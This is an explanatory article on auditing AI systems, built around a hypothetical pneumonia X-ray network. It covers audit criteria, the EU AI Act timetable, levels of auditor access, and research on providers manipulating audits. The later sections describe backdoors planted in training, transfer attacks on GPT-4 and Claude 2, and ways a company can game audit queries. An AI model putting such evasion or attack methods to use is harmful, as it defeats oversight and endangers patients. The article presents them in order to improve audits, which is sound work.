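# Auditability of AI systems across lifecycle phases and trust properties

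## What an audit of an AI system is

An audit of an AI system is a systematic check of evidence about the system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a documented verdict. Accountants have long checked company books this way, and technical inspectors have done the same for lifts and medical devices. Regulators, buyers and some makers now want audits of software that analyses medical scans or ranks job applicants. How much an audit can achieve depends on the system's *auditability*, the degree to which someone can check a given claim about it and reach a justified verdict.

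In a hypothetical example, a company sells hospitals a neural network, the type of AI model behind most image recognition, that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. The network gives each image a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above a fixed threshold, the software flags the image as suspected pneumonia and moves it to the front of the radiologist's queue. A radiologist still reads every image. To build the network, the company collected 120,000 past X-rays with their diagnoses: 70,000 from a university hospital, 35,000 from a city hospital and 15,000 from a small rural hospital. Every quarter the company adds recent images and retrains the network, so the version a hospital runs in April differs from the one it ran in March.

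The company makes these claims about its product:

- The network flags 92% of pneumonia cases, and wrongly flags 10% of images without pneumonia (performance).
- It does about as well in hospitals, and on scanners, that supplied none of the training images (robustness).
- An outsider cannot change its outputs by tampering with the images or the training data (security).
- Patients are at no greater risk with it than with an ordinary reading queue (safety).
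- The coloured overlay on each flagged image shows the region that led to the flag (explainability).
- For any past flag, the company can name the version that produced it and the data that went into that version (traceability).
- The company has listed the ways the product could cause harm and has dealt with the serious ones (risk management).

Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. An auditor can check the claim about past flags by picking twenty of them and asking to see the files. The claim about outsiders is harder to check because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

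### The parts of an audit

The *object* of an audit is the thing it examines. Here it could be one frozen version of the network, the whole product including the queue software and the threshold, or the company's way of working. The choice matters because a verdict on the March version does not automatically apply to the April version.

The *audit criterion* is the stated requirement against which the auditor judges the evidence. It should be specific enough that two auditors who apply it to the same results would have to agree. "The network is accurate" is too vague, but "The network flags at least 90% of confirmed pneumonia cases, in a sample of at least 1,000 such cases from a hospital outside the training data" is specific enough.

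*Audit evidence* consists of records, test results, interviews and observations, and its strength varies a lot. An auditor who runs the network on new images has stronger evidence for the 92% figure than one who reads the company's own test log, and the log is stronger evidence than an engineer's recollection.

The *verdict* is a judgement on whether the evidence shows that the object meets the criterion, with reasons that an outsider can retrace. A verdict can also be that the evidence is inconclusive, and for AI systems this ought to be fairly common. A *certification* is a formal statement by an independent body that a product or organisation meets stated requirements.

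The *auditor* can be the company itself, a customer or a third party. In an internal audit, the company's own staff check the system, ideally staff who didn't help build it. They can see everything, but they aren't independent of the company, which pays their salaries. In a customer audit, a hospital, for example, examines its supplier. The hospital has good reason to look for faults, but it sees only what the contract allows, and few hospitals employ people who can analyze a neural network. In a third-party audit, a body independent of both maker and user examines the system.

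The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses the same division between developers, deployers and outside providers, but applies it to *assurance*. Assurance includes audits and other ways of measuring and communicating trustworthiness. The department values third parties because they can verify systems independently and serve firms that lack the skills in house. It counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market in 2024 and valued the market at about £1.01 billion, with third-party firms making up a relatively small part. Independence is a matter of degree, since the company being audited usually pays the third party.

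### Auditing the organisation and auditing the product

Some audits examine a company rather than its AI, though people often then say that the AI "has been certified". ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures with which an organisation governs the AI it builds or uses. An auditor working to this standard would check whether the X-ray company has a procedure for assessing risks, who signs off a new version, whether staff follow the procedure in practice, and what happens after something goes wrong.

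A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditing bodies themselves (ISO/IEC, 2025). It covers impartiality and conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, and every stage of certification, from the initial audit through surveillance and recertification to suspension or withdrawal. One mandatory annex deals only with audit time, and another annex gives worked examples of how to calculate it. Audit time matters because certifiers compete for clients, and the easiest way to undercut a rival is to spend fewer days on site.

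A product audit examines the network. The auditor tests a particular version, inspects its data and documentation, and compares the results with requirements for that kind of product.

Neither audit can replace the other. The X-ray company could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if its April version misses a third of pneumonia cases, as long as it has a sensible testing procedure, follows it and records the results honestly. A good procedure does make such a failure less likely, and more likely to be noticed. Conversely, an excellent test result for April doesn't show whether the company will take the same care in July. A hospital would want both audits for a product that changes four times a year.

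### How a neural network comes about

A neural network consists of many simple processing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. In the X-ray network, the first layer receives the brightness of every pixel, and the last layer outputs the single number between 0 and 1. The millions of weights and a few similar adjustable numbers, together called the *parameters*, determine how the network computes that number from the pixels.

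A training program sets these weights, without anyone choosing them by hand or writing down what pneumonia looks like. They start out random, so the outputs are meaningless at first. The program feeds in a batch of X-rays with known diagnoses, measures how far the outputs are from the diagnoses, and calculates for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller. It adjusts all the weights accordingly and takes the next batch. After many thousands of rounds, the outputs match the diagnoses fairly well.

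A network can also do well on its training images by, in effect, memorising them. Developers therefore keep some images out of training and use them to measure how well the network performs on new cases. This evaluation is one stage in the sequence of planning, data collection, training, evaluation, deployment and operation described in *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022). The whitepaper came out of a workshop that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security held with the TÜV-Verband (the association of German technical inspection bodies) and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI. It includes the Certification Readiness Matrix, a table that scores auditability for each such phase and each trust property.

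### Why this is harder to audit than ordinary software

One of the three reasons Berghoff and colleagues give is that there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Suppose the X-rays measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey. The number of possible images is then 256 multiplied by itself about a million times, which has some 2.5 million digits. Nearly all of those images are noise that no scanner would produce, but there are still too many realistic ones to test.

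Being unable to test every input does not by itself set neural networks apart from ordinary programs. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, and nobody tests all of them. But an auditor can read that program, see that it treats a whole range of inputs in the same way, and use one or two tests to cover the range. An auditor cannot read a neural network this way, so a thousand correct answers give only statistical grounds for expecting the next one to be correct.

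Another reason is that the network's behaviour depends on its training data, so the network could be bad even if the company's code were flawless. Say the university hospital treats most of the severe pneumonia cases, and its scanners print a small letter in the corner of every image. Training may then produce weights that respond to the letter, because it helps predict the diagnosis. Test images from the same three hospitals follow the same pattern, so the evaluation doesn't reveal the problem, which appears when the network is used at a fourth hospital. Someone could also deliberately add misleading images to the training data. An auditor of ordinary software can largely concentrate on the program, but here the audit also has to cover the 120,000 images and their diagnoses, and the new ones added every quarter.

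Finally, people cannot read the inner structure. Even if the company handed over every weight, the auditor would have a list of millions of numbers with no indication of which ones respond to cloudy lung tissue and which to a letter in the corner. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell, for example, whether a hiring system has treated an applicant unfairly. Aleksandra Sowa writes in *Trial, Error, Trust* (Das Informatik-Magazin, 2026) that even the best scientists often do not understand what happens inside these models, in some cases years after their market launch.

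These difficulties affect some of the company's claims more than others. Berghoff and colleagues considered it relatively straightforward to extend classical audits to risk management and traceability, where the evidence is mostly documents. They said the open research problems were in security, safety, robustness and interpretability, and thought that breakthroughs allowing full auditability were unlikely in the near future.

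### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes much of this a legal duty, though its heaviest rules apply only to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring (Annex III lists these uses). It can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third-party check before sale. These laws cover medical devices, and diagnostic software like the X-ray network would normally need that check.

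The requirements themselves are in Articles 8 to 15, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with this year's changes marked. The provider, which here means the company, must:

- manage risks over the system's whole life;
- use suitable training and test data, and examine them for bias;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logging;
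- give users adequate instructions and make human oversight possible;
- reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

It must also run a quality management system, put the product through a conformity assessment (the Act's form of audit) before selling it, and monitor it afterwards.

Two auditors would apply the criterion "appropriate" differently. European harmonised standards should supply the detail, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. These standards are very late. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared. It covers quality management within the provider's organisation, so auditors still have no agreed European standard for how robust or accurate the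 product has to be.

The delay is a main reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of those rules would have applied. The timetable is now as follows.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, began to apply |
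| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date; most remaining rules, including transparency duties, began to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements start for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements start for AI in regulated products |

The relevant date for the X-ray network is 2 August 2028, because it is a medical device and therefore a regulated product. If the company has lawfully sold at least one unit of the same type and model before that date, it can keep selling without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The amending regulation gives no test for whether a quarterly retraining counts as such a change. The company could argue that the layers, training method and purpose stay the same, but new data can alter a network's behaviour as much as new code alters an ordinary program's. The Act's nearest definition,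 of a "substantial modification", excludes changes that the provider planned for in its initial conformity assessment, but a network that went on sale before that date will never have had such an assessment under the Act. Given this uncertainty, a prudent company would not rely on the exemption.

The Commission can now limit individual high-risk requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, which could lighten compliance duties. The compliance briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for the acts that will specify these limits.

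The larger change is still a proposal. In December 2025 the Commission put forward a reform of the medical device rules, COM(2025) 1023, that would also amend Annex I of the AI Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), moving medical devices from Section A to Section B. According to *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to devices unless the Commission adopted a further act to bring specific ones back. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and Council declined to make this move in the Digital Omnibus negotiations and moved only machinery to Section B. The separate device reform still includes the move for medical devices.

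Parliament's public health committee approved a version of that reform on 3 December 2026. This version largely retains the Commission's text, according to the professional society RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband warned on the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, so it is not neutral, but a hospital choosing between X-ray networks might share its concern. The reform is not yet law, and for now medical devices remain fully within the Act.

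## What auditability means

Researchers and inspectors broadly agree that AI systems should be auditable, but they mean different things by the word. Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature for *AuditMAI* and found no well-accepted definition that came with a concrete technical implementation. The definition determines whether the X-ray company can make its network auditable by keeping better records or must wait for researchers to invent new tests.

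### Four definitions

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability broadly, as the inherent characteristics, design features and underlying technical or organisational processes of an AI system that make an audit possible or easier. The arrangement of a network's layers would count, and so would a company rule that two engineers must approve each new version, even though that rule isn't really inherent to the network.

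They also quote a list of six qualities that raise auditability from Li and Goel's *Making It Possible for the Auditing of AI* (2024), a systematic review of research and regulation: traceability, accessibility, reproducibility (running the system again gives the same result), transparency, understandability and explainability. The qualities aren't weighted, so the list can't be used to decide whether a system with perfect logs but no explanations is more auditable than one with good explanations but no logs. There is also little evidence for such lists. In a conference paper the same year, *Operationalizing AI Auditability Measures*, Li and Goel (2024) called the measures in previous studies "conjectures without concrete evidence of their efficacy" and set out to test some of them on a college admissions system.

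Fraunhofer IAIS, a sister institute of Fraunhofer HHI, defines auditability much more narrowly. Its assessment catalogue, the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), uses the term to cover detailed technical documentation of a system and its data, together with the ability to trace and reproduce the system's outputs. The X-ray company would have to archive its training and test images, record which of them went into each quarterly version, store the weights of every version, list the exact software libraries used, and log inputs and outputs. The catalogue sorts its measures by the part of the system they concern, and it has no auditability measures for the AI component itself, so the company could meet all the requirements without changing how the network computes anything.

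Berghoff and colleagues asked whether the methods and tools for an audit exist. Their matrix shows what is "currently maximally possible" in auditing an AI system. A low score for security does not mean the X-ray company was careless, because even the most careful company would get the same score.

### The system, the preparation and the science

These definitions measure three different things, as three imaginary changes at the X-ray company show.

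Suppose the company replaces its network with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about measurements taken from the image. An auditor can read the whole program in an afternoon. The system itself has become easier to audit, even though the company's files and the available audit methods have not improved.

Now suppose the company keeps the network but wipes the server that holds the training images and logs. The network's weights and outputs stay the same, but the organisation's *preparation* has changed, so nobody can check any longer which images the network was trained on.

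Or suppose a university publishes a method that can prove, for a network of this size, that no slight change to the pixels of a given X-ray would reverse its flag. Part of the company's security claim can now be checked because the *state of audit science* has changed. The same is true for all its competitors, though none of these companies has done anything.

Verma and colleagues combine the system with the preparation, as does Li and Goel's list. Poretschkin and colleagues measure almost only preparation, and Berghoff and colleagues measure the state of the science. Different people have to act on each of these three things. Developers can simplify the system, managers can improve the records, and researchers can find new methods. A regulator who knows only that a product has "low auditability" can't tell whether to fine the company or fund research.

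Strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another, so an average of the three would hide serious gaps. Flawless logs don't help if nobody knows how to test for hidden weaknesses, and a test that needs the training data can't be run once the company has deleted it.

Waltersdorfer and colleagues define auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant artefacts, such as documents and logs, for answering concrete audit questions. Auditability in this sense depends on what the company is willing or obliged to hand over, and on the question being asked. One of their example questions, who created a model, needs a single document, while another, what its developers did to counter bias throughout development, needs records of the model's whole history. Even with accurate and relevant artefacts, an auditor may be unable to reach a verdict. The X-ray company, for example,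 could hand over every weight in its network and the auditor could still learn nothing from them.

### Transparency, explainability, accountability and compliance

*Transparency* is the availability of information about a system. The X-ray company could publish a 200-page report and still leave out the test results needed to check its 92% claim. It could also publish nothing but give one auditor access to its files under a confidentiality agreement. Under a definition of auditability reproduced on the IT Law Wiki, information about business models and intellectual property need not always be openly available.

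*Explainability* is the degree to which people can understand how a system reaches its outputs. An auditor can check which version of a system produced a past flag without understanding how it did so. Poretschkin and colleagues accordingly treat "transparency for experts", which covers this kind of understanding, separately from auditability. Verma and colleagues hold that a system can be auditable without being explainable, though they expect explanations to help.

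*Accountability* means that somebody has to answer for what the system does. Auditability does not guarantee this, although *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) summarises the European principle as a demand for systems that people can audit and "therefore" hold accountable. Verma and colleagues describe the case of COMPAS, software that estimates for US courts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk about twice as often as white people. The maker disputed that this was bias, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed courts to use the software, with warnings. In the Netherlands, by contrast, when outside audits found that the student finance agency DUO's method of selecting students for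 fraud checks was discriminatory, the government responded by apologising and announcing €61 million in compensation.

Auditability means that somebody can find out whether a system meets the requirements (*compliance*), so a system can be auditable without being compliant. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) calls auditability "required, yet not sufficient" for responsible use.

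### Four test cases

The first example is an *open-weight* X-ray model, whose makers have published the weights for anyone to download. The researcher who assembled the training images has left, and no record of them survives. The model does badly by the catalogue's standard, yet a hospital can run it on its own patients' X-rays and measure how many pneumonia cases it flags, probably more thoroughly than it could with most commercial products. The hospital can't establish whether the patients in the training images gave consent, or whether somebody deliberately added misleading images. Without a record, it also can't rule out that images from a public collection were in the training data, so it has to test the model on new ones.

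The opposite case is a closed model with complete logs. The maker keeps the weights secret and runs the model on its own servers, but logs every image, output, version and time. An auditor can compare the logged flags with the patients' later diagnoses to work out how the model has performed so far. An auditor can't use the logs to rule out a hidden weakness that nobody has triggered yet, and the maker's claim that the logs are complete also needs checking.

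*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) examines this problem for programs that take actions such as sending emails. A digital signature shows that the entries in a log are authentic, but it can't reveal an event that was never logged. The paper cites an experiment in which other researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's own software kept. A *hash chain*, which links each entry to the one before it so that later edits show up, detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. For the X-ray model, the hospital's image archive could serve as the outside record, since it shows how many images the hospital sent.

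The third case is a model that fits on one page. It consists of five questions about a chest X-ray, with points for each answer, and its maker describes it only as "supporting chest diagnosis". Everybody can see how it works, so it scores well on understandability and explainability, and an auditor can calculate how often it is right for any group of patients. Whether 80% is good enough may depend on whether doctors use the score to sort an emergency queue or to send people home, and on whether the patients are adults or children. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues want developers to define the conditions for which they design a system, including its users, its task and its data. Without such a definition, the auditor can measure how often the model is right but has no criterion for judging the result. The maker can easily fix this by writing down the purpose, but should do so before seeing the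 results. Otherwise, it could choose a purpose for which the model happens to do well.

DUO's method was about as simple, using only three factors: type of education, age, and distance from the parents' home. All three look neutral, and the agency could read its own rule at any time. The discrimination, which mainly affected students with a non-European migration background, came to light when outside auditors had a specific question and DUO gave them the data and documents to answer it.

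In the last case, the X-ray company has archived all versions, logged every flag and agreed that the network must flag at least 90% of confirmed pneumonia cases at a new hospital. The auditor tests 1,200 such cases, and the network flags 84%. Chance can't plausibly explain a shortfall that large, so the product fails. The audit still succeeds, because the verdict is clear and anybody can retrace how it was reached.

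A competitor with careless records might get the verdict "inconclusive" for a product that is just as bad. If hospitals regard "inconclusive" as less damning than "failed", companies have a reason to keep poor records. Zhao and colleagues recommend that auditors name the record that would have settled the matter and report its loss as a separate finding. A buyer could go further and agree in advance with the seller that missing evidence counts against the seller.

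### Whether an auditor has to understand the system

Many people find it obvious that nobody can audit a system that nobody can explain. Fraunhofer HHI (2021) wrote that the decisions of deep learning systems, meaning neural networks with many layers, "cannot be sufficiently traced and verified", although it concluded that auditing procedures needed development, and not that they were impossible. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues call explanations vital to auditability. Spelled out, the argument might run as follows:

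1. An audit must end in a justified verdict on how the system will behave in use.
2. Auditors can test only a tiny share of the inputs the system might receive.
3. To justify a verdict on the untested inputs, they must know how the system turns inputs into outputs.
4. Nobody knows this for a deep neural network.
5. Therefore nobody can audit a deep neural network.

Premise 2 is true, and premise 4 is close enough to true for a network like the X-ray one. Premise 1 is too broad, since some claims are only about the past, such as which version produced a flag in March. The main weakness is premise 3, because pollsters can learn a lot from a random sample about voters they never asked, even though they don't know how voters make up their minds.

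Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 pneumonia cases at random from a hospital's patients, and the network flags 920 of them. If its true rate at that hospital were only 90%, it would flag 920 or more cases in about one sample in fifty. The auditor therefore has good grounds to conclude that the rate is above 90%, however many layers the network has. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends this kind of reasoning, called hypothesis testing, as a workable approach to auditing despite the complexity of modern AI. To run the test, the auditor only needs to submit inputs and see the outputs.

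Auditors have already measured the errors of AI systems without an explanation of how the systems worked. In a 2018 study called Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that infer a person's gender from a photograph. According to Verma and colleagues, IBM's program was wrong for about 35% of dark-skinned women and 1% of light-skinned men. IBM later improved the program. The journalists who analyzed COMPAS also checked its error rates, even though its formula was secret. Verma and colleagues say this secrecy kept outsiders from fully auditing COMPAS, which is true of claims about how the formula weighs its factors.

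Sampling stops working when a claim covers cases that an auditor can't sample. Results on the 1,000 images are weak evidence of how the network will handle a scanner that comes onto the market next year. They are even weaker evidence of how it will handle an attacker, who searches for an image that fools the network instead of picking one at random. For such claims premise 3 is much more plausible, and something like the original conclusion follows: without some insight into how the network works, an auditor can't confirm that no attack will ever succeed.

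The auditor might still refute that claim, since one successful attack is enough. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar asymmetry for claims that every action complied with a policy. One authenticated violation can contradict such a claim, but supporting it requires evidence that no violation went unrecorded. So even a system that nobody understands can fail a security audit, though it may be unable to pass one.

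### Auditability is relative to a claim

In all these examples, the same system is auditable for one claim and not for another, so it makes little sense to ask whether a system is auditable without saying what the auditor is supposed to check. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) already described auditors who assess whether developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness are accurate. Under the procedure in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), auditors first judge provisionally from the documents whether given criteria are met, then make a final judgment after verifying the evidence.

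Zhao and colleagues give the most exact definition. A claim about an agent is auditable when four things are fixed before the verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required, and the rule for deciding. The auditor must be able to obtain the records, and their writers must be named. The verdict is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The claim "our agent is safe" is not auditable under this definition because it leaves all four unspecified.

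The X-ray company's safety claim, that patients are at no greater risk than with an ordinary reading queue, fails it too. One danger is that pneumonia patients whom the network misses may wait longer than they used to, because flagged patients move to the front. An auditable version might be that from April to June, at the city hospital, pneumonia patients whom the current version missed waited no longer on average than pneumonia patients did a year earlier. The hospital's archive has the waiting times and the company's log has the flags. The two sides would still have to agree on a sample size and on how large a difference to tolerate. Zhao and colleagues' scheme doesn't help with that, because it doesn't cover sampling. They also haven't tested the method, and their worked example uses invented records.

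The new version is much narrower than the claim it replaces, leaving out the other hospitals, the summer, and patients harmed by a false alarm. The example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* narrows in the same way, from "a person approves every external email" to a statement about emails with attachments in a single month. A company could exploit this by offering only claims that are easy to check and that it is sure to pass, so it should not choose the claims alone. Anyone who scores a system's auditability must also choose which claims to score. The X-ray network's "security" could score high if the word refers to the log of who accessed the server, and close to zero if it refers to attacks that nobody has invented yet.

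## What access an auditor needs

Whether an auditor can settle a claim also depends on what the company lets the auditor see and do. A hospital that can only send X-rays to the network and see which ones it flags is less able to settle a claim than an inspector who has the weights and training images and can work in the company's office.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With *black-box* access, auditors can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which here means submitting X-rays and seeing which ones the software flags. *Grey-box* access adds some internal values. These may be only the number between 0 and 1 that the software compares with the threshold, or also the *activations*, the values that the network's neurons compute for an image. With *white-box* access, auditors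 have the whole network, including its weights, and can retrain it or calculate anything from it. *Outside-the-box* access covers things around the network, such as the training data, the documentation, the company's own test results and help from its engineers. The paper also includes source code in this group, although auditors can't do much with the weights without at least the code that runs the network.

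For the X-ray network, each kind of access would settle some claims and leave others open.

| Access | Claims an auditor can settle | Claims that stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (queries only) | The network flags at least 90% of pneumonia cases at a new hospital. A particular altered image fools it. | Hospitals use the same version that answered the auditor. No altered image will ever fool it. |
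| Grey-box (queries with internal scores) | A lower threshold would catch more cases without too many extra false alarms. Covering the region under the coloured overlay lowers the score more than covering another region. | Nobody planted a hidden weakness during training. |
| White-box (weights and the code that runs them) | The file on the hospital's server is identical to the one the auditor tested. | The training images came from the three hospitals the company names. |
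| Outside-the-box (documents, data and staff) | The company can name the version and the training images behind a past flag. It dealt with the serious risks on its list. | The network flags 92% of pneumonia cases on new images. |

An auditor who has every document but can't run the network would have to take the 92% figure from the company's own test log. A thorough product audit therefore needs both documents and some access to the network.

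### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful, but argue that they miss too much. Auditors have to guess which inputs might cause trouble, so they tend to overlook failures that ordinary test images don't trigger. One example is a *backdoor*, a hidden rule planted during training, such as giving a low score to any image with a certain mark. Queries also don't show which part of a product failed. If the software doesn't flag an obvious case of pneumonia, the network may have scored the image too low, or the software may have cropped it badly beforehand.

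An auditor with the weights can search for failures much more efficiently. The auditor can apply the calculation that adjusts the weights during training to an image's pixels instead, to find which ones to brighten or darken to push the score in the wrong direction. Without the weights, the auditor has to estimate this from many queries or try changes more or less blindly. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on the language models GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a calculation on a different, openly available model and then trying the result on the target. The method is therefore powerful, and outsiders can sometimes use it without the target's weights.

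White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose the auditor trains a small second program to detect whether an image had the scanner's letter in the corner, using only the X-ray network's activations. If the program does no better than chance, the network probably isn't using the letter. This is better evidence than a few hundred queries with and without the letter, though it isn't proof, because a more capable program might still have found a trace of it. Casper and colleagues suggest this kind of test for chatbots that may adapt their answers to a user's politics.

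Some faults are easiest to find in the data. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. In the X-ray company's archive, an auditor might find a batch of images with the wrong diagnoses.

Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google had a point about error rates, since nobody can work out the 92% figure by reading the code, but that point doesn't extend to the company's claims about security and training data.

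*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Querying a system gives concrete evidence about that specific system, works for any type of model, and exposes fewer of the developer's secrets than deeper access would. The paper doesn't settle when an auditor needs more than black-box access, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than it appears to.

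To measure how much access helps an audit, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model the auditors could see, how many queries the auditors could make, and how large the auditors were. More queries and larger auditors helped more than access to the model's internals when the task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or its answer to a different input. Both results come from small models trained for the study, so the numbers may not apply to the X-ray network. The researchers also tested lie detection on four large language models, where access to a single inner layer gave most of the benefit.

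A hospital that can't get the model's weights could ask for more queries instead, but only to check claims about averages. Estimating an average mainly requires a large sample, but a larger sample doesn't help if the answers are false.

### When the company can prepare for the questions

Query results are faithful to how a system behaves in practice only if the company treats the auditor like any other user, although *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also says that they are guaranteed to be. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool for advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked which search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what came up. The regulators then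 saw a cleaner platform than Meta's users did.

Several research teams have studied mathematically how far a company can go with this. Most of their results concern the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between two groups in the share that gets a positive answer. For the X-ray network, it could be the share of women's images it flags minus the share of men's. Equal shares aren't necessarily desirable here, because pneumonia may be more common in one group, but the gap is easy to analyse.

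*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the company answers honestly during the audit but may replace the network afterwards. The new network must give the same answers on the images the auditor used, since the auditor could send them again. The auditor knows the model's type but not its weights. The question is how much the gap could change without the auditor noticing.

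If the model type is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the largest possible change is

2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested).

If the auditor tests 10% of all possible women's images and 10% of all possible men's images, the gap can still change by up to 1.8, on a scale where 2 is the maximum. This limit depends only on the shares tested, so choosing the images carefully gives no more protection than choosing them at random. A random sample still measures the gap at the time of the audit, but it gives almost no information about a replacement.

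No real network can produce every possible pattern, so the researchers prove a similar result for models that can reproduce any answers on an audit set of limited size and still follow a chosen rule almost everywhere else. In experiments on three datasets, more flexible models generally left more room for manipulation, and simple models left very little on the larger datasets. These results apply to yes-or-no answers and to gaps between two groups, and they assume that the auditor sees only the model's answers. An auditor who could compare the weights before and after would notice the replacement immediately, so the researchers want regulators to have more than black-box access.

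*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers a more dishonest company, which recognises the auditor's questions and gives false answers. The auditor can defend against this by knowing roughly what honest answers look like. If the company also knows what the auditor expects, it can find answers that look both fair and honest whenever such answers exist. The auditor should therefore keep a private set of images with known diagnoses. A company that changes flags to make two groups look equal will have a higher error rate on these images.

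This method works best when honest models rarely make mistakes, because a few extra errors then stand out. In an experiment on recognising smiles in photographs, the amount of unfairness a company could hide fell towards zero as the auditor used more images. In the other three experiments, one on photographs and two on census records, a company could still hide some unfairness even when the auditor used up to 5,000 examples. The auditor also needs to know how many errors an honest model would make.

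Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues instead hide which questions the auditor will use. In an ordinary audit with 200 women and 200 men, a company can reduce the measured gap by one percentage point by changing just two answers. If the auditor included five *canaries*, questions to which the deployed network's real answers are already known, they would expose the two changes at most about 2.5% of the time. In the new method, the company has to answer a much larger set of questions, say 2,000 images, and fix its answers in advance. The auditor then retrieves 400 of those answers with *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic technique for fetching entries from a database without revealing which ones. Because the company doesn't know which answers the auditor will retrieve, it has to change many more to reduce the gap by the same amount.

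In the researchers' calculations on three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because their formula gives a number of changes sufficient to pass with 80% probability, and a company might need fewer. The method also did poorly when one group was small. In a dataset where the smaller group made up about 8%, the auditor would rarely detect manipulation even with 50 canaries.

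### Why developers limit access

A model's design and weights are trade secrets, and even limited access can reveal some of them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that a language model's internal probabilities can reveal its size and parts of its architecture. Goyal and colleagues add that outsiders have used plain queries to extract training data, or to train a model that imitates the original. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, observe that companies are becoming more secretive as competition grows.

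Security is another reason to limit auditors' access. Someone who steals the weights can take their time searching for attacks, and a report on a product's weaknesses can help attackers too. The X-ray company also has to protect the privacy of the patients whose images and diagnoses are in its archive. Finally, supervising auditors takes up engineers' time.

Some of these concerns are not unique to auditors. Charnock and colleagues mention that an auditor who works for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. But developers also regularly hire each other's researchers, and Casper and colleagues think this may be the greater risk.

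### Secure rooms, trusted hardware and proofs about a hidden model

The simplest compromise is for auditors to work on the company's premises, on its computers, under a confidentiality agreement. They get full access and the model's weights never leave the building, though travel and supervision make this expensive. As a precedent, Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

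Auditors can also work remotely. They write an analysis, the company's server runs it on the real network, and they get back the results but not the weights. They could first practise on a mock version of the model and data. Some results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so the company needs a way to object to a request, and someone has to settle any dispute.

With *trusted hardware*, a sealed area of a processor runs the auditor's test on the company's network, and neither side sees the other's material. Both sides have to trust the processor's manufacturer. According to Charnock and colleagues, such systems still require all parties to be online at the same time.

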